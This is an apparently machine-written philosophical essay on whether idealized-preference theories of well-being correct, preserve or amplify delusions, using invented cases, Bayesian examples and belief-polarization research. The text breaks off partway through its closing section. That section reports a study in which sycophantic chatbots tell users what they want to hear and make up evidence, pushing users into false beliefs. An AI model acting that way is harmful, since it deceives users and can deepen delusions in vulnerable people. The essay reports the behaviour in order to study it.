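# Do Idealized Preferences Correct or Amplify Delusions?

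## Idealized preferences and delusions: the basic ideas

Idealized preferences are what a person would want under improved conditions, such as having full information and making no errors of reasoning. Many philosophers, and some economists, hold that these preferences determine what is good for the person. A delusion, in psychiatry, is a belief that someone holds with great conviction despite strong evidence against it, and that the person's culture does not share. People with delusions often want things because of them, such as protection from a persecutor or a life with a celebrity who they believe loves them. The implications of an idealized-preference theory for these wants depend on what happens to the delusion when the conditions improve.

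### Why theories of the good appeal to better-informed wants

The desire-fulfillment theory is the simplest theory that ties a person's good to what they want. It holds that getting what one wants is good in itself and failing to get it is bad. Much of its appeal comes from an intuition that Chris Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. It is hard to believe that anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things that will never interest her at all.

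Ignorance is a problem for the simple theory. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration, while clear fluids would soon make him better. The simple theory implies that the milk is good for Lonnie because he wants it, but most people would say he wants the wrong drink. The usual solution is to idealize his preferences, counting what he would want if he knew he was dehydrated and vividly grasped what each drink would do to him.

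Heathwood doubts that the repair is necessary. On his view, getting the milk would be good in itself for Lonnie but bad for him overall, because the resulting illness would frustrate many of his other desires. This view avoids having to guess what a better-informed Lonnie would want. But it relies on the person having enough other desires that the mistake would frustrate, and someone whose desires nearly all stem from one false belief may have few of those.

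A harder question is why improved wants should have any authority. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense only because the time does not depend on the watch. He argues that improving desires likewise makes sense only if desires are instruments for detecting a good that exists independently of them. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best has reason to cleanse her palate between flavors, even if the answer depends on her liking. That is a good answer for Lonnie, but it is incomplete for delusions, since a man can have an accurate idea of what moving house would be like and still be wrong about why he has to move.

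### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, started from a drinker who knows that champagne will disagree with him but wants it anyway. The drinker foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so Sidgwick took the desirable to be what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. For a person's good on the whole, the forecast must cover every consequence of every course of action open to him.

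Sidgwick also saw that the absence of regret proves little. Some conduct changes a person's desires so that he comes to prefer the lesser good, and he may live contentedly that way until he dies. Sidgwick therefore asked what the person would want now, before any such change. He thought this was an intelligible account of a person's good, but he ultimately preferred to define it as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. The two accounts can give different answers about a delusion. The factual account depends only on how the facts would change someone's desires, but desires can be out of harmony with reason even if no fact would change them.

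In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) considered whole lives rather than single desires. He supposed that a rational plan of life determines each person's good. This is the plan the person would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry the plan out.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), came closer to describing a procedure. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", although it is not an actual school of therapy. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Brandt excluded rewards, evaluative language, the prestige of the therapist and artificially induced moods, so that only facts and logic could change the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. James Sennett,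 in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that facts have no effect on a fully psychotic adult, so all of that person's desires would count as rational. Brandt could answer that he had normally functioning people in mind, but Sennett points out that many of them also have cravings that no fact will dislodge. Brandt himself accepted that some desires learned too firmly in childhood to be extinguished count as rational. Psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about whether evidence really leaves delusions untouched. Where it does, Sennett's objection seems right.

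Railton imagines an improved version of an actual individual, A. This version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means to his ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's circumstances. It isn't what A+ wants for himself, since A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for. For example, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton summarizes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

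An ideal advisor is a fully informed and rational version of a person, whose wishes for the actual person are said to determine what is good for that person. Using an advisor helps with acquired tastes. If James Griffin knew everything about caviar, he might love it, but serving it to the actual Griffin, whose palate is untrained, would not benefit him, and an advisor could take account of that. A full-information theory is any theory that ties a person's good to what the person would want if fully and vividly informed, with or without an advisor. Kurt Norlin's (1995) version, from his review of one of the critics, requires the information to be imaginative as well as intellectual and to cover the various ways the person's life might go.

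Such theories have had prominent defenders, but critics doubt that an ideal advisor would be possible or kind. Railton's version is still debated. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Xuanpu Zhuang (2025) argues that if a man feels nothing for music, his informed self's love of it may give him no reason.

### What counts as a delusion

The standard definition comes from the glossary of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual. It defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person firmly sustains despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A false belief that involves a value judgment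 counts as a delusion only if the judgment is so extreme that it defies credibility. Much of what a deluded person cares about will therefore fall outside the definition, even if they would never have cared about it without the delusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) recounts philosophers' objections to nearly every part of this definition. The requirement that a delusion be false is the easiest to challenge. A man may be convinced on absurd grounds that his wife is unfaithful, hold to this belief against all argument, and happen to be right. The DSM-5 itself drops the word "false" in its chapter on schizophrenia, where it describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This matters for idealization because full information would give the husband better grounds for his belief and no reason to abandon it.

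Researchers also dispute how fixed delusions are, and conviction in them can fluctuate. Carolina Flores argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence that bears on their delusions, but resist it because of other factors, including motives. According to Max Coltheart and colleagues, people with delusions never see contrary information as contrary in the first place, because they interpret it in light of the delusion and fill any gaps with invented explanations, much as an obstinate scientist does with data that threaten a favorite theory. If Flores is right, better conditions could help people use their capacity to respond to evidence, but on Coltheart and colleagues' account, more evidence may simply give them more to reinterpret.

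Coltheart also asks why a belief that a whole community holds could not be a delusion. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a reference for physicians, defines a delusion as "fixed, false, and idiosyncratic", and the third condition matters because so many people in the general population have fixed, false beliefs. That gives diagnosticians a good practical reason to keep the cultural exemption, but it has no bearing on whether the belief would survive full information. A theory of the good has no obvious ground for treating a false belief more leniently because a community shares it.

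Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. Beliefs respond to evidence, fit with a person's other beliefs and guide action, and delusions can lack each of these features. People with the Capgras delusion, who think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, may worry about the missing relative and yet be friendly or even flirtatious with the supposed impostor. Gregory Currie concludes that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs, and Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that they lie somewhere in between. But some people do act on their delusions, even when this does them serious harm. One man who believed he had a second head attacked it with an axe and then tried to shoot it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that ordinary beliefs, including prejudices and superstitions, are often irrational in the same ways to a lesser degree. That seems a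 strong reply, and most psychologists and psychiatrists do treat delusions as beliefs. If Currie were right about some cases, though, full-information theories would face a difficulty with them, since correcting the person's beliefs would leave the imagining in place.

### Ordinary error and conspiracy belief

Lonnie is wrong about what his body needs, but he is not deluded. A doctor could explain dehydration to him in a minute, and he would presumably order water. His error lasts only because nobody has told him, so it hardly matters how an idealization informs him. A deluded person, by contrast, has usually heard the objections already.

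The boundary between delusions and other irrational beliefs is nevertheless a matter of degree. Some studies have found that people with delusions need less evidence than others to settle on a hypothesis, and that people with persecutory delusions tend to blame others for bad events. But reasoning biases are common in everyone, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the irrationality of delusions does not differ in kind from that of other beliefs.

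Conspiracy beliefs are more like delusions, since they too can be implausible and very hard to change. But delusions are usually held by one person and tend to isolate that person and disrupt everyday life, whereas conspiracy beliefs are usually shared by a community and can strengthen friendships and protect people from anxiety. Their origins may also differ. Many delusions begin with a strange experience, such as a familiar face that no longer feels familiar. Conspiracy beliefs more often begin with mistrust of official sources, for which members of mistreated groups may have good reason. Researchers disagree about how much the mechanisms overlap. The social difference is probably the important one for idealization, because informing someone who believes in a conspiracy may mean repairing their trust in a source of information, and it is far from clear that this would be enough for someone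 with a delusion.

### Martin and Ruth

This section compares two invented cases. In the first, Martin believes that a neighbor is poisoning his tap water, but the water is clean. Because of this belief, he buys bottled water, wants to move away and wants the neighbor prosecuted. He also wants to be safe and to live near his daughter, and he would want these things even if he had never suspected the neighbor.

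Ruth has built her life on the belief that she has a divine mission. Nobody else, inside or outside her religion, accepts that she has one. If she lost the belief, she would also lose much of what gives her days purpose. Real patients face losses of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believed for many years that he was a famous broadcaster. In its example, he comes to accept that he has been mentally unwell, and this discovery may bring low self-esteem, depression and thoughts of suicide.

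### Correct, preserve, amplify

Idealization can have three results for someone like Martin or Ruth. It may *correct* the delusion, removing it along with the wants that rest on it. Martin then loses interest in the prosecution but still wants to live near his daughter. It may *preserve* the delusion and those wants, as in Sennett's objection to Brandt. Or it may *amplify* them, as when Martin reads a laboratory report that his water is clean, concludes that the laboratory is protecting the neighbor, and now wants both prosecuted.

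In Railton's account, full information corrects delusions almost by definition. A+ has complete knowledge, so Martin-Plus cannot believe in the poison. But this stipulation doesn't explain how the actual Martin could become Martin-Plus, or how much of Martin would be left. Brandt's procedure doesn't guarantee correction, because it presents Martin with the facts repeatedly and the result depends on how he responds.

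Railton recognized the difficulty, though he did not discuss delusions. In one footnote he allowed that giving people the information and powers they lack may disturb their psychology and so change the interests one hoped to discover. In another he suggested that a large change of belief could proceed as a series of small, easily predicted ones, provided that their order makes no difference, which he called a big "if". That condition looks even more doubtful in Martin's case. He may trust the laboratory's report if he first learns that the laboratory has no ties to the neighbor, but if he sees the report first, he may distrust the laboratory and discount whatever it tells him later. Improving his reasoning before his beliefs could be worse, since he would be better at explaining the evidence away.

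Ruth's case raises a doubt about what full information includes. On one common version of the theory, the informed person knows all the facts that are not matters of value. Whether God has given Ruth a mission seems to be such a fact, if it is a fact at all, but testing the water won't settle it. Hopkins Guides advises caution in calling a belief delusional when nobody can know the truth with reasonable certainty, and gives religious beliefs as an example. A theorist who includes "there is no mission" among the facts that Ruth-Plus knows has answered a religious question before the idealization begins.

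Changing a person's beliefs also doesn't settle what happens to their desires. Railton observed that people's desires tend to grow more alike as their beliefs do, and hoped that fixing everything A+ believes might largely determine what A+ wants. Martin's wish for bottled water would probably disappear once he stopped believing in the poison, but his hatred of the neighbor, which he has felt for years, might take longer to fade.

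## How a false belief shapes what a person wants

Losing a delusion does not affect all of a person's wants in the same way. *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire* (Jian 2020) discusses a passage in which David Hume says a passion is unreasonable only if the person supposes that something exists when it does not, or chooses means that will not achieve the end. Martin has chosen useless means, since bottled water cannot protect him from a poison that isn't there. If nobody has given Ruth a mission, she has devoted her life to something that does not exist. Hume's list leaves out wants that began with a false belief but no longer depend on it, and people with long-standing delusions may well have many of those.

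### Means, projects and leftover wants

If both delusions vanished overnight, Martin would stop buying bottled water, which he wanted only as a means to being safe. He would still want to be safe, and nothing he valued for its own sake would have changed.

Ruth wanted to carry out her mission for its own sake, but that goal makes sense only if somebody gave her a mission. Nobody did, so she wakes up with nothing to carry out. She also loses her reason for whatever she did to serve the mission. If she used to fast in order to hear her instructions, for example, she no longer has any reason to fast. Unlike Martin, she has no remaining goal for which she could look for better means.

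Other wants are left over from the delusion. Suppose Martin took up water chemistry to catch the neighbor and came to enjoy it, and Ruth began visiting a hospice because she thought God had commanded it and grew fond of the people there. The delusions led to these wants, but Martin and Ruth would now keep them even without the delusions. Leftover wants can also be ugly. Martin might still hate the neighbor after he stops believing in the poison.

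| Want | Connection with the delusion | When the delusion goes |
|---|---|---|
| Martin: bottled water | Means to being safe | He drops it but still wants to be safe |
| Martin: punishing the neighbor | Presupposes a poisoning | There is no crime to punish |
| Martin: water chemistry | Began with the delusion | He carries on |
| Martin: living near his daughter | None | He still wants it |
| Ruth: fasting for instructions | Means to the mission | She drops it, and the end goes too |
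| Ruth: carrying out the mission | Presupposes that God gave her one | There is nothing to carry out |
| Ruth: visiting the hospice | Began with the delusion | She keeps going |

Real wants are harder to sort. Martin may want the neighbor prosecuted to stop the poisoning, in which case prosecution is a means to safety, or he may want justice for a crime that never happened. He may also want both. One possible test is whether he would lose interest if the neighbor moved to another continent. It is also hard to predict which wants will be left over, and Martin himself may be a poor judge of whether he would still enjoy chemistry with nobody to catch. Some harmful wants, such as ranking thinness above survival, may involve no factual error, and the table does not cover them.

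### The case for leaving wants as they are

Mark Murphy and Heathwood both reject idealization and hold that a person's actual wants determine what is good for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states the simplest form of this theory. On this version, satisfying a basic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake, is good for the person to the degree that the desire is strong, and frustrating it is bad to the same degree. The value of a life is the sum of these amounts.

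A desire for a mistaken means adds nothing to this sum. Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the band the Pixies, so only hearing them makes him better off. In Heathwood's other example, a woman wants snow in the mountains solely for a ski trip that she later has to cancel, and the snow then does her no good. Martin's bottled water does him no good either. He wants safety, but the tap water is already safe, so he has wasted his money. We can reach this conclusion without imagining a better-informed Martin, because the bottled water doesn't serve the end he already has. Murphy goes further and denies that instrumental desires exist. On that view, Martin presumably wants safety and has a false belief about how to get it, and only the belief needs correcting.

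This seems right, but Martin's wants may be more complicated than the argument assumes. He probably wants to feel safe as well as to be safe, and he may want the feeling for its own sake. If so, the simple theory implies that bottled water does him some good while he is afraid, because it makes him feel safe. That is plausible, since taking the bottles away would not help him. Heathwood himself has doubts about ignoring instrumental desires altogether. A father who wants to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

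Mistaken basic desires need a different treatment, because the person wants the thing for its own sake. Heathwood treats them as he would treat Lonnie's craving for milk, where satisfying the desire is good in itself but bad overall. To show that satisfying such a desire is good in itself, he compares two lives of a thirsty man, who drinks from a polluted river in only one of them. If both lives ended a few minutes later, before the man could fall ill, the one with the drink would be better.

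The same reasoning applies to Martin if he comes to want to leave his street for its own sake. If that desire has a strength of 3, his desire to live near his daughter has a strength of 8, and moving would take him far from her, then moving scores 3 − 8 = −5 and staying scores 8 − 3 = +5. He should stay, even though the theory has not corrected his belief about the water.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli defends the rival view against several objections, including that reconstructing informed preferences is not feasible. But the reconstruction is surely harder for Ruth than for Lonnie, because many more of her wants would have to change.

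Leftover wants count in full on the simple theory. Heathwood imagines wanting a vacuum-powered haircutting device only because late-night advertising persuaded him when he was tired. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does him no good, because on his theory a desire must last while the person is getting its object. If he is still pleased with it, he has benefited, because a suspicious origin is not enough to make a desire defective. By the same reasoning, Martin's chemistry is good for him. If Martin still hates the neighbor, the neighbor's misfortune is also good for Martin in itself.

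Many readers will accept the first result but resist the second. Heathwood could reply that hatred tends to frustrate a person's other desires, and that a theory of what is good for Martin does not imply that anyone should give it to him. His later refinement, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, may also help in some cases. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only attraction. If Martin still checks his taps every night out of habit but finds no appeal in it, the checking adds nothing to his well-being. But Ruth is deeply attracted to her mission, so the refinement does not exclude it.

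### When the end has a false premise

Neither of Heathwood's replies applies to Ruth. She wants to carry out her mission for its own sake, and pursuing it need not frustrate her other desires, since most of them serve it. His theory still implies that she is doing badly, however fulfilled she feels. She wants to be carrying out the mission God gave her, and nothing she does can make that true, so her strongest desire is frustrated every day.

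John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass looks similar to Ruth's case but has a different result. Heathwood thinks the man is well off and that stopping him would probably harm him. The man is getting what he wants, because the grass is there and he really does count it, whereas Ruth could be just as content without getting what she wants.

Some philosophers would soften this verdict because they hold that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects their experience. They have in mind cases like Derek Parfit's, in which a stranger he once met and wished well recovers from an illness, and he never hears about it. On that view, the failure of Ruth's mission would not harm her as long as she never found out. The view also implies that a spouse's secret affair does no harm, which many people refuse to accept.

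Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley offer another way out, which the philosophy blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains and partly disputes. They hold that a desire relates a person to two propositions, the object of the desire and a condition for the desire to apply. A child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas is not getting what she wants, but it seems wrong to call her desire frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley call it cancelled, like a conditional bet whose condition was not met. The natural way to add this to the simple theory is to let cancelled desires count for nothing, so Ruth's mission would be neither good nor bad for her.

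Whether Ruth's desire is cancelled depends on exactly what she wants. The blog post suggests asking whether the absence of the thing wanted is bad from the person's own point of view. Someone who wants tea with sugar is disappointed to find no sugar, so that desire is frustrated. If Martin learned that there had been no poisoning, he ought to be relieved that there was nobody to punish, so his desire for punishment looks cancelled. Ruth would more likely grieve, because she wanted to have a mission, not merely to carry one out if she had one. Her desire therefore seems frustrated. Shaw (2019) doubts that philosophers need the extra category of cancelled desires, at least for desires that people want satisfied only if they still have them. Shaw argues that a more conventional theory can explain those desires once it separates a desire's satisfaction from the psychological senses of "satisfaction".

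Jian argues that a desire for something that cannot come about gives a person no reason to act, because desires aim at their own realization and such a desire is defective by its own standard. European explorers in the late sixteenth century wanted to discover El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America. They knew what finding it would be like and would presumably have loved it, but it did not exist. This is awkward for Sobel, who defends idealization on the ground that it gives people an accurate understanding of their options, because the explorers' understanding was already accurate enough. Ruth may likewise understand perfectly what it would be like to carry out a divine mission, but on Jian's account her desire would still give her no reason to pursue it.

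All of these accounts can explain, without consulting an informed version of Ruth, why the mission is not good for her. So Murphy and Heathwood seem to be right that idealization is unnecessary for this purpose. But none of the accounts identifies anything that would be good for her instead, and the table suggests that an informed Ruth might not know what would be.

### What is left for Ruth

If most of Ruth's wants depend on the mission, removing the delusion leaves her wanting visits to the hospice, ordinary comforts and perhaps a few friendships. Under an idealized theory that only deletes the mission, her good would consist of these, which is a thin account of the good of someone capable of such devotion.

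After losing the belief, Ruth might still think that if God had given her a mission, it would be better to carry it out than to neglect it. This preference is easy to mistake for a desire, but Bradley distinguishes the two in a comment on the blog post. He describes a desire as something "warmer", with a pull like that of an urge. Ruth's preference shows what she used to care about, but it has no pull and gives her nothing to act on because she no longer thinks she has a mission.

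The simple theory does better here if it considers her whole life. It counts each desire only while she has it, so her old devotion stops counting once she loses it, and any new desires count once she has them. Heathwood would therefore compare the life in which Ruth keeps the delusion with the life in which she loses it, including whatever she would come to want afterward. She might find new work she loves or find nothing, and the loss itself can be very distressing. Which life is better depends on the help she gets, her age, her health and probably luck, so examining her present desires could not settle it.

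### How generally to describe an end

One could also say that Ruth's real end was to serve others, and that the mission was her mistaken idea of how to do it. Described this way, her end survives and only her means were wrong, as with Martin, so Heathwood's argument about means applies to her as well.

But if we describe a person's end broadly enough, almost any project with a false premise becomes a mistaken means to it. Jian gives the example of a man who wants the glass in front of him because he thinks it is gin, when it is really petrol. If he wants that very glass of gin, he cannot have it. If he wants a glass of gin within reach, he might get one, since there could be another nearby. If he just wants some gin, his end involves no mistake about that glass. Similarly, Ruth's end could be to carry out this mission, to do God's will, to serve others, to have a purpose or simply to live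 well. Each is easier to achieve than the one before but tells us less about Ruth, and the last is an end everyone shares.

The choice of description can also reflect the values of the person choosing it. Ruth may well remain religious after she stops believing in her mission, in which case "to do God's will" is closer to what she had in mind than "to serve others". A secular doctor might prefer "to serve others" because it is the one the doctor can endorse.

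Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, borrows James Griffin's comparison of a desire to a contract, whose clauses can be narrow or broad. On this account, a typical desire has several clauses, and fulfilling one of them does not fulfill the desire. This is meant to explain why getting what one supposedly wanted can feel empty. If Ruth wanted to serve others as someone chosen by God, a volunteer job at a food bank would fulfill only the clause about serving others, so she might find the job empty.

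We can't determine what people want just from what they say, because their words leave out much of what they mean. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that someone who wants milk does not get what they want if the milk is spoiled. Similarly, Ruth might sincerely say that she wants to serve others but have only one kind of service in mind. We also can't assume that the broad end is the real one, because, as Jian points out, a person can plan a wedding in every detail and want exactly that wedding as an end in itself.

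A better reason for saying that Martin wants safety is that this desire explains things he does that have nothing to do with the neighbor, such as locking his doors and looking before he crosses the road. The same test applies to Ruth. If she has always gone out of her way for people, even when her mission gave her no reason to, then she does want to serve others, and describing her goal that way identifies a value she already had. Her hospice visits are some evidence of this, though she might be fond of those particular people and have no interest in helping anyone else. If she helped people only when she believed God had ordered her to, then describing her goal as serving others reflects what someone else thinks she should have wanted.

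Even a value that is truly Ruth's own may not be part of her own good. Barrett observes in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If a person's welfare depends only on what she wants for her own sake, and Ruth wants to help others purely for theirs, then helping them fulfills her values without making her better off. Heathwood is less strict and thinks devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children do well. Ruth might benefit in the same way.

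Full information may not determine what Ruth should do next. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Similarly, an informed Ruth could take up nursing or gardening without making a mistake, and the facts about her mission would favor neither. If she chooses nursing and comes to love it, it will be good for her from then on, whether or not she had wanted it all along.

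## When new evidence weakens a delusion and when it strengthens it

A theorist can imagine a better-informed Martin in two ways. In *belief replacement*, the theorist stipulates that Martin now has true beliefs, whatever it would take for him to acquire them. In *evidence exposure*, the theorist gives him evidence and he reasons about it in his own way. Belief replacement always corrects the delusion because the correction is part of the stipulation. The result of evidence exposure depends on what else Martin believes, how he reasons and who chooses the evidence.

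### Where Brandt and Railton stand

Most full-information theories fall between these extremes. Railton's is close to pure replacement, since nobody has to persuade A+ of anything. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is close to pure exposure, since Martin responds to the facts in his own way.

The phrase "full information" hides this difference. Suppose Martin reads a complete and accurate file about his water and believes none of it. He has full information in the sense that every fact is in front of him, but he does not know those facts. Making the file more vivid would not help, because he can already picture clean water but doesn't think it comes out of his tap.

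Sennett complains that Brandt considers only how a desire does respond to the facts, never how it ought to. He suggests that three categories might be more natural than Brandt's two. Facts would change an irrational desire, create or strengthen a rational one, and have no effect on a non-rational one. A desire would then not count as rational just because the facts leave it unchanged. But if Martin reads the laboratory's report and now wants the laboratory prosecuted too, the facts have created that desire, so it would, awkwardly, count as rational.

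### A clean laboratory test

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising degrees of belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the probability that there is poison divided by the probability that there is none. When new evidence arrives, Martin should multiply his odds by how likely the evidence is if there is poison, divided by how likely it is if there isn't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | poison) / P(evidence | no poison)

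Martin starts 90% sure that the water is poisoned, so his odds are 9 to 1. A laboratory then tests the water and finds nothing. He thinks this result is 5% likely if there is poison and 95% likely if there isn't. His odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of about 32%. A second, independent test with the same result would lower the probability to about 2%.

At 32%, Martin is no longer convinced, but he may keep some of the desires that came with his conviction. Hardly anyone would drink water they thought had a one in three chance of being poisoned, so he could sensibly go on buying bottled water. He would have much less reason to want the neighbor prosecuted. Evidence may have to lower confidence in a delusion far below 50% before all the desires based on it disappear, and the protective ones will probably last longest.

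Now suppose Martin is 95% sure that a poisoner would also have corrupted the laboratory. A corrupt laboratory always reports clean water. If there is no poison, nobody has a reason to corrupt the laboratory. A clean result is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 95.25% likely if there is poison and still 95% likely if there isn't, so it hardly changes his odds.

| Martin's evidence | Likelihood if there is poison | Likelihood if there is none | Belief in poison afterward |
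|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 90% |
| Clean test, laboratory trusted | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| Clean test, laboratory probably corrupt if there is poison | 95.25% | 95% | 90% |
| An official letter of reassurance as well | About three times as high as without poison | – | 96% |

In the third row, Martin has applied the rule correctly. The test does change his mind, but about the laboratory, which he now thinks is about 90% likely to be corrupt, up from about 86%.

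To be consistent, he would also have to stay at about 90% if the laboratory had found poison, because on his assumptions that result is about as likely with poison (4.75%) as without it (5%). Many people in his position would presumably treat such a report as proof. Anyone who does that but dismisses a clean report from the same laboratory is making an error that an ideal reasoner would not make.

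### Beliefs that absorb the blame

Martin's belief about the laboratory is an *auxiliary belief*, a supporting belief that explains away evidence against the main one. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) points out that scientists rely on such beliefs too. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier also attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist, and he believed in it until he died.

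Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to show how the blame should be divided. Let *h* be the main belief, that there is poison, and let *a* be the assumption that the laboratory is honest. Suppose that the evidence does nothing except rule out that both are true. Then

P(h | evidence) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

If Martin is 95% confident that the laboratory would be honest even if there were poison, his confidence that there is poison drops from 90% to 31%. If he puts its honesty at 5%, his confidence drops only to 89.5%. (These numbers differ slightly from the table's because the formula treats an honest laboratory as infallible.) In this formula, the evidence never strengthens the main belief, so distrust of this kind can preserve a delusion but can't amplify it.

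On Gershman's analysis, a good reasoner can use a new auxiliary belief only if it was reasonably probable beforehand. If the idea of a corrupt laboratory first occurs to Martin when he opens the report, he is not entitled to treat it as 95% likely. So ideal reasoning would rule out excuses made up on the spot, but not old suspicions, which someone who has believed in a poisoner for years has had plenty of time to form.

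Gershman writes about ordinary and scientific beliefs, and leaves open whether people actually reason like this. But some patients do something similar. Schlimme (2013), in *Is acting on delusions autonomous?*, describes Mrs. F., a 59-year-old woman with chronic schizophrenia who often met the spirits of the dead. Her grandmother's spirit told her that a skin condition on her feet was a fungal infection, and she treated it as athlete's foot without success. Two years later a doctor made a different diagnosis, and his treatment soon helped. Mrs. F. concluded that the voice had misled her and that she could not trust every voice. But she didn't want to hold this against her grandmother, because she no longer knew whether the spirit had really been her. She explained the bad advice by doubting who that spirit was, without giving up her belief in spirits.

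To persuade someone like this, Gershman recommends weakening the auxiliary beliefs before challenging the main one. Suppose Martin picks a foreign laboratory himself and thinks a poisoner would have only a 20% chance of corrupting it. A clean result now lowers his confidence that he is being poisoned from 90% to about 69%. A second such laboratory lowers it to about 36%, and a third to about 13%. This works only if corruption at one laboratory would not make corruption at the others more likely. If Martin thinks his neighbor is powerful enough to buy all three, the extra tests add little.

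### Reassurance as a sign of a cover-up

Evidence strengthens a delusion when the person thinks it is more likely if the delusion is true than if it is false. Suppose that after the clean test, Martin gets an unsolicited official letter saying his water is safe. The letter might reassure his daughter, but Martin thinks officials seldom write such letters for no reason, and that this one is three times as likely with a cover-up as without one. He also thinks poisoning would almost certainly involve a cover-up. His odds on poisoning therefore rise from about 9 to 1 to about 27 to 1, and his belief from 90% to 96%.

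When two people with opposing views see the same evidence and both become more confident, psychologists call it belief polarization. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, proved that it can be rational, though many psychologists have considered it plainly irrational. If the evidence depends only on whether the disputed claim is true, two rational people who agree about how it does so must move in the same direction. If something else also influences the evidence, and they disagree about that, they can rationally move apart. Martin and his daughter disagree about one such influence, whether officials are hiding something.

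A closer parallel is a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Batson gave people a story about church leaders who covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. The less religious readers became less certain of their religious beliefs, and the more religious readers became more certain. Batson suggested that the believers were reacting defensively. Jern and colleagues suggest instead that someone with a Christian worldview may expect the followers of the son of God to have their faith challenged, so a challenge fits the belief. Someone with a secular worldview may think that such challenges would be rare if Jesus were divine. With the probabilities in their model, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to about 87% and a skeptic's falls from 18% to about 14%.

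Jern and colleagues claim only that Batson's experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that his readers actually used it. The pattern also isn't especially common. It appeared in about 5% to 12% of trials when they filled in the probabilities at random in models that allow people's beliefs to move apart.

Good reasoning also can't let every possible outcome strengthen a delusion. If getting a letter would make Martin more suspicious, not getting one has to make him less suspicious. Suppose he is 90% sure there is poison, and thinks a letter is 60% likely if there is and 20% likely if there isn't. A letter should then raise his belief to about 96%, and the absence of one should lower it to about 82%. Weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is, these two figures average to the 90% he started with. If Martin takes a letter as proof of a cover-up and silence as proof of a better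 cover-up, he has broken Bayes' rule.

Dorst concludes in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization is irrational whenever people can predict it, whatever their background beliefs. Dorst rejects those assumptions because he thinks predictable polarization can be rational. But a theorist who keeps the assumptions can at least say that an ideal reasoner could not expect in advance to become more deluded, though an unlucky run of evidence could still have that effect.

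### Evidence selected to agree

Nobody chose Martin's letter or test results to please him, but chatbots often agree with or validate what the user says, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Some users have come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether perfect reasoning would protect someone from such a chatbot.

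In the model, a user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out believing each is 50% likely. In each round, she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and reports on one of them. Each piece has a 60% chance of favoring the true answer and a 40% chance of favoring the false one. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

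An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one gives whichever reply will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes up evidence if necessary. It isn't designed to promote any particular view about vaccines. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At first, they assumed that the user believes the chatbot is impartial.

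For each setting, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer. Each reply changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence once twelve more replies have favored the false answer than the true one.

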